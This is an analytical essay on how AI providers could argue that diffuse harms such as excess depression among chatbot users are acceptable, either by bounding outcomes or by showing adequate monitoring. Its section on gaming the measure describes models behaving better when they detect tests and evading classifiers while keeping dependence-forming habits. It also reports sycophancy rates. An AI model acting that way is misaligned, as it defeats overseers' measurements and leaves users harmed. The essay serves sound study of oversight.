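# Bounding outcomes or showing adequate processes: two ways to argue that an AI provider's diffuse societal harms are acceptable

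## Safety cases and harms spread across a population

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly about accidents. AI developers and researchers have more recently begun to adapt them. A company that runs a chat assistant for millions of people could try to write a safety case about diffuse harm, which is harm spread over many people in amounts too small or too common to trace individual cases to the system. Examples would be a small rise in emotional dependence across the whole user base or a slight drift in what users believe.

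The top-level claim in such a case could be that the total harm caused by a system stays below a stated limit (an outcome-bounding claim), or that the provider's monitoring, detection and response are good enough to keep harm acceptable (a process-adequacy claim). Both names are convenient labels for positions described in various ways in several literatures.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

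For example, *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), includes a sample claim that the fuel keeps its radioactive fission products in during normal running and in the faults that the designers anticipate. The argument might be that the products escape only if the metal cladding around the fuel fails, the cladding fails only above a certain temperature, and the fuel doesn't get that hot in any anticipated fault. The evidence would then be heat calculations, reports that validate the computer code behind them, laboratory tests on cladding and operating records from similar reactors. The stated context would be a particular reactor and fuel, run within specified limits, until the next periodic review, which ONR normally expects at least every ten years. Even if all the tests are sound, the case can fail because someone left a fault off the list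 of anticipated faults.

An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk. In the UK, an operator must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace this principle to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Above a certain level, though, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and the system must not operate.

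### Origins in goal-based regulation

British law came to require safety cases after a series of disasters. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licences that required a safety case. In July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that every offshore operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The requirement was extended to the railways in 1994, during privatisation and after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment.

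These changes reflected a shift from prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator writes technical rules and the operator shows that it has followed them, to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator shows, by whatever means suit the plant, that it has met it. The reasoning was that operators know their own systems best and that detailed rules lag behind fast-moving technology. A good safety record alone could not show that an operator had met the goal. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns that low counts of harm may reflect luck as easily as design. However, Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without empirical proof that they worked better than the alternatives.

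Safety cases are attractive for AI because the technology changes quickly and developers understand it better than regulators do. But they suit AI less well than they suit aviation and nuclear power, where they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that generative AI has none of these.

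### The first AI safety cases and the BIG argument

Early work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, focused on catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) defined a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They illustrated the scale with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and gave 0.1% over a deployment period as a possible ceiling on the probability. Buhl and colleagues sketched a case in which the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Both papers acknowledge that safety cases could address other risks, but neither develops the idea. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused its own programme on loss of control and autonomy.

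Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case neither defined severe harm nor gave a reason for leaving out lesser harms. To proceed, the review defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, arising from a single incident. This definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as 50,000 people each having a bad year, however large the total.

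Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on frontier AI safety cases mostly concerns whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from design to decommissioning. This difference matters a good deal for harms that appear only after months of ordinary use.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to widen the scope of safety cases. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper proposes a stack of arguments, linked so that a reader can trace an ethical claim down to the test results that support it. At the top is an ethics argument based on four principles from medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for autonomy), supported by transparency. Below it is a safety argument for each AI system in its actual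 setting, and below that an argument for each model in the system, whether general-purpose or trained for one task. For the justice argument, the developer has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected.

This structure lets a safety case include a rise in dependence or low mood, under harm and under autonomy, and requires the developer to say who bears it. The size of the rise is harder to establish. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and their worked examples mostly involve hazards tied to a particular place or patient. In one example, a satellite must identify 95% of the active wildfires it images, which an engineer can check against fires on the ground. Nobody has an equivalent list of true cases for measuring a small excess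 of depression among an assistant's users.

### Traceable accidents and diffuse harm

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators knew who the victim was and which vehicle hit her, and they could reconstruct the crash. When harm is diffuse, real people still suffer it, but no one can tell which of them would have been well without the product. The system's part in the harm can be seen only in the total across the population.

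Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, and models the governance of societal harm on environmental law, which also protects an interest of society at large. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns any harm that exists only in aggregate to a "systemic" layer. Diffuse harm overlaps with both the societal and systemic categories but matches neither, since it can consist entirely of ordinary individual misfortunes added together.

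Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, look instead at harms that build up over time. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, yet over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder for the user to consider. They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. A reviewer who inspects answers one at a time will miss harm that accumulates over one person's history or is spread across many people.

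Some harm from chatbots is traceable or nearly traceable. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from people who reported damage to their own mental health or to that of someone close to them. The accounts describe delusional beliefs, chatbots that seemed to confirm them, and serious consequences at work and in hospital. Because the accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report, the study treats them as an early signal and draws no conclusion about how common such harm is or what caused it. Even this signal would be weak for diffuse harm, because someone who has a slightly worse year than they would otherwise have had is unlikely to suspect the assistant, and even less likely to report it to a researcher.

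### A hypothetical assistant

Suppose that an assistant has 100 million weekly users, the same people all year, and that it may slightly raise the yearly rate of depressive episodes among them. The assistant is hypothetical and so is every number attached to it. Say that 5% of these users would have had an episode in the year without the assistant, and that with it the figure is 5.05%. Excess harm is the harm that occurs with the system minus the harm that would have occurred without it:

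$$E = N\,(p_1 - p_0) = 100{,}000{,}000 \times (0.0505 - 0.05) = 50{,}000$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $p_1$ is the yearly rate with the assistant and $p_0$ is the rate without it. Fifty thousand extra episodes is a great deal of suffering, but it is one extra episode for every 2,000 users. If each user holds five conversations a week, that is one for every 520,000 conversations, and there may be nothing wrong with any of those conversations.

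### Why the provider cannot simply measure it

The provider's records don't show what happens to users after they close the app. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be weakening users' judgement, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They assessed this potential from the text of the conversations, so they couldn't tell how users were affected afterwards. User ratings don't fill this gap and may mislead, because users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential.

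*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that incident schemes which score events one at a time will miss harm at the level of a population. It cites OpenAI data from 2025 on roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The argument is sound, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT caused, because some unknown share of these users would have had the same problems without it.

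That unknown share is $p_0$, and the provider has no group of people in which to measure it directly. Non-users are not a suitable comparison group, at least not without a lot of adjustment, because they differ from users in age, health, loneliness and much else. Li and colleagues note that when someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. They also cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, so excess harm could be negative for some users, and conceivably for users as a whole.

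Depression is also common for reasons that have nothing to do with software. The hypothetical users have 5.05 million episodes in the year, of which about one in a hundred is excess, and a doctor who examined every patient could not tell which ones. If the assistant had caused a rare and distinctive illness instead, a few dozen cases might have been enough to reveal the problem.

Excess harm is harder to measure and define when there are several providers. Many people use more than one assistant, along with social media that may affect their mood in similar ways, and no company sees its rivals' conversations. The definition is also unclear, because "without the system" could mean a world missing only the hypothetical assistant or a world with no such assistants at all. In the first case, many of its users would switch to a competitor, so its excess harm might be close to zero. The same might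 be true of each competitor, even if all of them together did considerable damage. Compared with a world that has no such assistants, the figure could be far larger, so a provider that states a number has to say which comparison it means. Separate limits also add up, so four providers that each stay under 60,000 excess episodes a year could still cause more than 200,000 in total.

### The two claims applied

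For the hypothetical assistant, an outcome-bounding claim might be that it causes fewer than 60,000 excess depressive episodes a year among its users. The claim is true under the assumed rates, but the provider cannot observe those rates and would have to infer an upper bound on $E$ from indirect evidence. A process-adequacy claim might be that the provider would notice and correct a rise in depressive episodes due to the assistant before the harm became unacceptable. To support this claim, the provider would not need to estimate current harm, but it would need to define "unacceptable" and explain how it would notice the rise without observing $E$ directly.

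Sources on safety cases treat the second claim differently. Sujan and colleagues expect a safety case to show, among other things, that processes are in place to monitor whether risk controls work. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and that following a good process is not enough. On their definition, the provider's monitoring could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the top claim would still have to be about harm.

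## The case for claiming a limit on total harm

A provider's procedures matter to users only for the harm they prevent. A company with excellent monitoring could still sell an assistant that causes 500,000 excess depressive episodes a year, and a product could be harmless by luck without any monitoring. On this view, a safety case should therefore state how much harm remains.

A stated limit can also be shown to be wrong. If the hypothetical provider claims fewer than 60,000 excess episodes a year and a sound study finds 90,000, the claim is false, however hard the provider's staff worked. A regulator can also add the figure to those from other companies, or weigh it against the good that the assistant does.

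Finally, a limit leaves the provider free to choose how to meet it. Legal scholars call this goal-based approach performance-based regulation, and an emissions limit is the usual example. The freedom is most valuable when nobody knows which remedy will work, as is often the case with AI. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 models for behaviour that could foster unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or posing as a replacement for friends. More time to reason before answering did not help Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 30.8% of the checks with no reasoning time and 30.9% with the most. A regulator might have required longer reasoning in the hope of better behaviour, and for this model the rule would have cost money without reducing failures. However, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, cautions that the case for performance-based rules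 remains mostly theoretical, with little empirical research behind it.

### From use to harm

The provider can't observe total excess harm, so it would have to build the figure up from parts:

$$H = N \times r \times d \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of users exposed, $r$ is the number of risky conversations each has in a year, $d$ is the excess chance of harm from one risky conversation, and $s$ is the severity of each case, such as the average length of an episode. Multiplying $N$, $r$ and $d$ gives the number of excess cases, which is $E$ in the earlier example. Severity converts that number into an amount of suffering.

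The hypothetical assistant's users hold 26 billion conversations a year. Suppose that one in a thousand, or 26 million, is risky. If these conversations cause all 50,000 excess episodes, then $d$ is one in 520. To defend its limit of 60,000 episodes, the provider would have to show that a risky conversation raises the chance of a depressive episode by less than about one in 430. If the average episode lasts six months, 50,000 episodes amount to 25,000 years of depression.

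Providers know $N$ well, at least for their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of people who use ChatGPT at more than a billion a week. Providers can also measure how long people use an assistant. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Neither figure measures how that use affects people. Providers can estimate $r$ by running automatic classifiers over conversations, and $s$ from clinical research on how long episodes last and how disabling they are. But $d$ depends on how users would have fared otherwise, which the provider's records can't show.

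The product also assumes that only risky conversations do harm. If each of the 26 billion conversations instead added one chance in 520,000, ordinary ones would account for nearly all of the 50,000 episodes and a count of risky ones would miss them. A complete calculation would add up the harm from every kind of conversation $k$, including the unremarkable ones:

$$H = N \sum_k r_k\, d_k\, s_k$$

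The provider would then need a separate estimate of $d$ for each kind.

### Counting risky conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates that are relevant to $r$. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of conversation. For each, OpenAI estimated how common it was and how much a recent update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses, meaning those that didn't fully comply with the company's guidelines. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

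| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall against GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

At a billion users a week, the same rates would mean 700,000 people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million showing signs of heightened attachment, with some overlap. Neither figure measures excess harm. OpenAI gave no rate for depression, the harm in the hypothetical example. It began with psychosis and mania, and said its work on suicide already addressed the most acute depression.

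Estimating $r$ from these figures requires knowing how often people in distress receive a bad answer. OpenAI reported how far that rate fell in live traffic but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The company did publish absolute test scores. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its automatic grader rated the new model 92% compliant, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. But OpenAI chose conversations its models were likely to handle badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

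The clinicians' ratings have limits too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. It also says that its prevalence estimates may change materially, and that later measurements may not be comparable because its methods are still developing. That would be a problem for a safety case, because nobody could check a limit set under one year's definitions against a count made under the next year's.

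OpenAI's later reports focus on the quality of responses. Neither *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) nor *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) updates the prevalence rates. The second reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, also evaluates responses.

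Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to measuring $r$, because they rated what the assistant did as well as the state of the user. Their 1.5 million Claude conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the potential that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to the assistant, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Severe potential for false belief, as when the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot, was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds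 appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked in the transcripts for signs that any of this had happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. The search also covered the much larger group of conversations with moderate potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe conversations that ended in a false belief.

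Even a correct division wouldn't give $d$, because these cases aren't necessarily excess harm. Someone who took up a conspiracy theory while talking to Claude might have taken it up on a forum instead. A provider that claims a limit also needs an upper bound, but Sharma and colleagues describe the rates as probable lower bounds, because many people never return to a conversation to report how things went.

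### Errors in the count

Automatic classifiers make mistakes, and when the target is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't publish its system's error rates, but a hypothetical classifier shows how much they matter.

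Suppose that the classifier flags 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of those who don't (its specificity). Suppose also that the true share is 0.07%. In a million users, 700 show signs and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\frac{630}{630 + 9{,}993} \approx 5.9\%$$

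A provider that simply reported the share of users flagged would give a figure of 1.06%, about fifteen times the truth. It can correct for this if it knows the error rates. With $f$ for the share flagged, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, the corrected share is

$$p = \frac{f - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.010623 - 0.01}{0.89} = 0.0007$$

This recovers the 0.07%, but only because the specificity is exactly 99%. If the provider assumes 99% and the true figure is 98.9%, the formula gives 0.18%, more than double the true share. If the true figure is 99.1%, the formula gives a negative share. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-checked cases of people with no signs of illness. Estimating it to within a hundredth of a point, which the provider would need for a reasonably accurate result, would take nearly four million.

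A cheaper method is to have people review a sample of the flagged cases and count how many are right. This corrects for false alarms but not for cases the classifier missed. The example has 70 missed cases among roughly 989,000 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000, so a reviewer could check thousands of users without finding one. Missed cases are the more dangerous error for a provider that wants to state an upper limit, because they make the estimate too low, while false alarms make it too high.

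The Anthropic study had both problems. Its screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of anything it measured, and dropped the rest before the main rating. In the main rating, more than 95% of the model's judgements fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since it counts as a match if a person rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe. The researchers say their results shouldn't be taken as precise estimates.

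### When the count is zero

For a serious and recognisable event, such as an assistant giving suicide instructions to someone in crisis, a provider might search a large sample of conversations and find none. Statisticians have a simple rule for what that result supports. Suppose that the event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent conversations. The chance of seeing none at all is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

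$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no events in a sample of 1.5 million conversations therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above two per million. A service with a billion conversations a week could still have about 2,000 events weekly without exceeding that rate. To lower the limit to ten a week, the provider would need to examine 300 million conversations and find no events.

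The real limit would probably be higher, because conversations aren't independent. Suppose the 1.5 million came from 300,000 people with five conversations each, and a vulnerable person's conversations either all go wrong or all go well. The provider has then effectively sampled only 300,000 cases, and the limit rises to 10,000 events a week. If its reviewers would recognise only half of the events, the limit doubles to 20,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

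The hypothetical assistant's main problem is that an excess depressive episode leaves no unmistakable mark in a transcript, not that there are too few conversations. Its limit of 60,000 episodes in 26 billion conversations is about 2.3 per million. If every excess episode left such a mark in one transcript, a sample of 1.3 million conversations with no cases would be enough to support the claim. The assumed true figure of 50,000 is so close to the limit that a sample of this size would probably contain two or three cases, and the provider would then need a larger one. Without such a mark, the provider would have to compare two rates, because depression is so common that the count would never be zero. That comparison takes much more data.

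### The missing factor

Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the same gap. It examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. In stress tests on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor. The researchers note that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and they propose interviewing people afterwards.

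Huang and colleagues are just as careful about EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark, or standard set of tests. They drew up a code of conduct for assistants with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, then collected 969 opening messages, some from real users and some rewritten from real messages. Of the 3,147 checks on the replies, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8%, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. They chose messages that had drawn bad replies from older models, so these rates are probably well above those in everyday use. They also state that they measure precursors of harm. Measuring harm itself would require observing users over time.

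Without evidence about $d$, the provider can only state a limit that is too high to be useful. If every risky conversation caused an episode, the hypothetical assistant would cause 26 million episodes a year. The provider can lower the limit to 5.05 million, because its users have only that many episodes in total and the excess can't be larger. Lowering it further, to 60,000, requires evidence about what happens to people.

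Providers have a stronger basis for claiming that harm has fallen. If a new model halves the number of risky conversations, and those that remain are no more dangerous than before, it at least halves the harm they cause, whatever $d$ is. OpenAI's 65% to 80% reductions could support this argument. However, the remaining failures may well be worse on average if the update mainly removed blatant ones that users would have ignored. A large reduction from an unknown level may also still leave an unacceptable amount of harm.

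A provider could estimate $d$ by following users over months, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to a different version of the assistant. The study would need to be large. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study by OpenAI and an MIT lab that had troubling findings about heavy users. The study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. But three employees said that some of their colleagues doubted the study's size and rigour, and the company did not use the idea for months.

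### Gaming the measure

If providers can't measure harm, a regulator would probably set limits on something they can measure, such as the rate of flagged conversations. The main objection to stated limits is that companies would then improve the measured figure and neglect the harm. Makers of heavy diesel truck engines did this in the United States in the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested the engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains. Manufacturers built engines that passed the test but, after some time on the open road, switched to a mode that performed better and polluted more.

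*The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, puts the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million. Volkswagen later used the same trick for nearly seven years, selling cars that met the standard in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

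Like an engine that runs cleaner in a laboratory, an AI model could behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to cheat. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the reasons for caution about its results, and has a section on cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded. Training can also distort the measure. An assistant trained to score well on a dependence classifier might learn to avoid the phrases that the classifier detects while keeping the habits that make people dependent.

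A company can follow a limit honestly and still cause harm. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese describes American rules that required child-resistant medicine containers. Adults also found the containers hard to open, so some left them open, and the risk of poisoning rose. An assistant could similarly meet a limit on emotional dependence by cutting short its conversations with lonely people, some of whom might have nobody else to talk to.

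Defenders of limits have a good reply to part of this objection. Coglianese concedes that gaming can arise under any kind of regulation, although performance standards may make it more likely. A company that has to show good monitoring can produce impressive paperwork as easily as a car maker can game a laboratory test. In the diesel cases, the companies gamed the laboratory test, but the legal limit still gave investigators a number to compare with exhaust emissions on the road. If the law had required only a sound emissions-control programme, it would have been harder to prove that Volkswagen had broken it.

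Regulators can also make the measure harder to game. According to the advocacy group PEER, the truck engine makers' 1998 settlement required tests on vehicles in actual use. The closest equivalent for an assistant is a test that its developer hasn't seen. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so their developers could have trained them on the public messages. The two models still had the lowest failure rates on the unpublished conversations, at 20.1% and 24.0%, which suggests their improvement was more than memorisation.

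Outside researchers can also take their own measurements. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three external institutions each designed and ran studies on about 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers were free to publish inconvenient results. To protect privacy, they saw only totals by category, which Claude produced by answering their questions about each conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

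These safeguards would make it harder for a provider to understate how often its assistant behaves badly, but they wouldn't show how much harm the behaviour does. A sensor on a moving car measures the pollutant itself, whereas an independent researcher with access to every transcript would see only conversations. Testing a limit on depression in the same way would require assessing the users' mental health.

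## The case for claiming that monitoring and response are adequate

Even if a provider can't measure the harm its assistant does, it can look for signs of harm and act on them. It can review conversations, survey users, compare versions of a model and withdraw one that seems harmful. An inspector could check now whether the provider does these things, while a credible estimate of how much extra depression the assistant causes might take years.

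By the time such an estimate was ready, the product it described might no longer exist. Providers replace their models often, and people find new uses for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. A regulator who set limits on harm before that change might have omitted emotional dependence, but a team that monitors how people use the assistant has at least a chance of noticing a new harm. The provider can also change the assistant for everyone at once, while a toy manufacturer has to recall toys from people's homes.

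### Management-based regulation

The theory behind this position comes largely from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). A regulator can tell firms which technology or methods to use, or set a standard for their results. A third option, management-based regulation, is to require firms to plan, which means identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting problems.

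American meat, seafood and juice processors work under a system of this kind, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor maps each stage of production, finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. If it breaches a limit, it must find and fix the cause and keep the affected food off the market. The processor chooses the limits itself, and inspectors check its plan and records.

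Coglianese and Lazer compare the three approaches by the burden each places on the regulator. Prescribing technology is workable when most firms have similar operations and their technology stays stable over time. Setting standards for results is workable when the regulator can easily measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when harm is hard to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to suit them.

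This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms can work out how to reduce harm more cheaply than the government can. The second is that the government knows broadly what it wants, and that firms will plan properly and carry out their plans, either voluntarily or because the government can make them.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI providers

Harm from an assistant is hard for a regulator to measure, and the provider can't easily measure it either. A meat processor can send a sample to a laboratory and learn within days whether it contains Salmonella. An AI provider knows far more than any regulator about its models and its users' conversations, but not much more about how those users fare afterwards. It knows better than the regulator how to change the assistant's behaviour, but it may know little more about which behaviour hurts people.

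Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI also varies too much for fixed rules. Models differ in design and training data and change quickly, and people can use the same general-purpose model for research, coding or drafting. The outputs of concern may be too numerous or too hard to define, or it may be practically impossible for an outsider to monitor them. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-specified risks, such as a rule that a chatbot must give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

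The argument is convincing about change over time but less so about differences between companies. A handful of firms run the largest general-purpose assistants, and these products are more alike than a juice plant and a slaughterhouse. If reminders to take a break turned out to prevent dependence, a regulator could require every provider to use them.

How much a regulator has to enforce also depends on the provider's incentives. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm left alone plans if the expected gain from carrying out the plan exceeds the cost of planning. It learns the actual gain or loss only after planning, and carries out the plan if there is a gain. When neither condition holds, the regulator has to enforce both planning and implementation. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. In food safety, their example, investigators struggle to trace contamination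 to a particular plant, so the plant has too little to gain from preventing it. Diffuse harm is even harder to trace, so an AI provider's incentives are probably at least as weak.

Enforcing only the second step can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. That chance is worth $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The firm would then expect to lose $100,000, before counting the cost of planning, so it does better not to plan. Similarly, a provider that had to fix every problem its research uncovered would have a reason not to study depression among its users, so the regulator would have to require the study as well.

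It would then have to judge whether the study and the repair were any good. Coglianese and Lazer admit that the conditions that make harm hard to measure may also make good management hard to recognise. AI adds to the difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems and that the science has reached no stable consensus. Coglianese and Crum warn that without audits, firms may "go through the motions". This risk remains even with inspectors permanently on site. American reviewers who examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 found incomplete hazard analyses at 42 of them.

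### Safety performance indicators

An inspector therefore needs some way to tell a working process from good paperwork. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) offers a method developed for self-driving cars. The method builds on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires companies to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold that, if crossed, shows the claim is false.

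The hypothetical assistant's provider might use indicators like these, with invented thresholds:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely discourages users from seeing other people | Share of sampled conversations in which it does so | 1 in 20,000 |
| Very long sessions are uncommon | Share of weekly users with a session over three hours | 1% |
| The standard version causes no more depression than a more cautious one | Difference in yearly rates between users randomly assigned to each version | 0.02 percentage points |

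An indicator that stays within its threshold doesn't prove the claim, because it detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. For example, users might become just as dependent through many short sessions as through one long one.

The figures for conversations and session length are leading indicators, which come before harm. The comparison of depression rates is a lagging indicator, which counts harm that has already happened. UL 4600 doesn't let a company rely on lagging indicators alone, because people have been hurt by the time those indicators change. AI providers are more likely to have the opposite problem, with plenty of leading indicators from transcripts and few or no lagging ones. The standard also strongly recommends checking predictions based on leading indicators against later lagging ones and adjusting the leading indicators accordingly, which a provider can't do without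 outcome data.

Ratiu and colleagues set out the argument that companies usually leave unstated when they rely on indicators. Its top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid for the whole life of the product. To support this claim, the company must show that its indicators cover the safety case, that it collects and analyses violations in time, and that its responses work. Ratiu and colleagues then write challenge claims, which are statements that would undermine the argument if true, so that the company can look for evidence of them.

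### Do the indicators cover the harm?

In Ratiu and colleagues' pattern, lagging indicators should capture every accident, loss and near miss of the whole system. Leading indicators should predict losses early enough for the company to react, and every important part of the safety case should have its own indicators.

An AI provider could support this claim by listing the ways its assistant might harm people and linking each to claims and indicators. The list would need to cover features such as memory and notifications as well as the wording of replies. The provider should also show how it compiled the list, for instance from clinicians' advice, complaints and published research, and state which harms it left out.

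The broadest challenge claim is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open, changing world. Others are that the indicators miss too many violations, that nobody can guarantee in advance that leading indicators will predict losses, and that the safety case is too large for indicators to cover.

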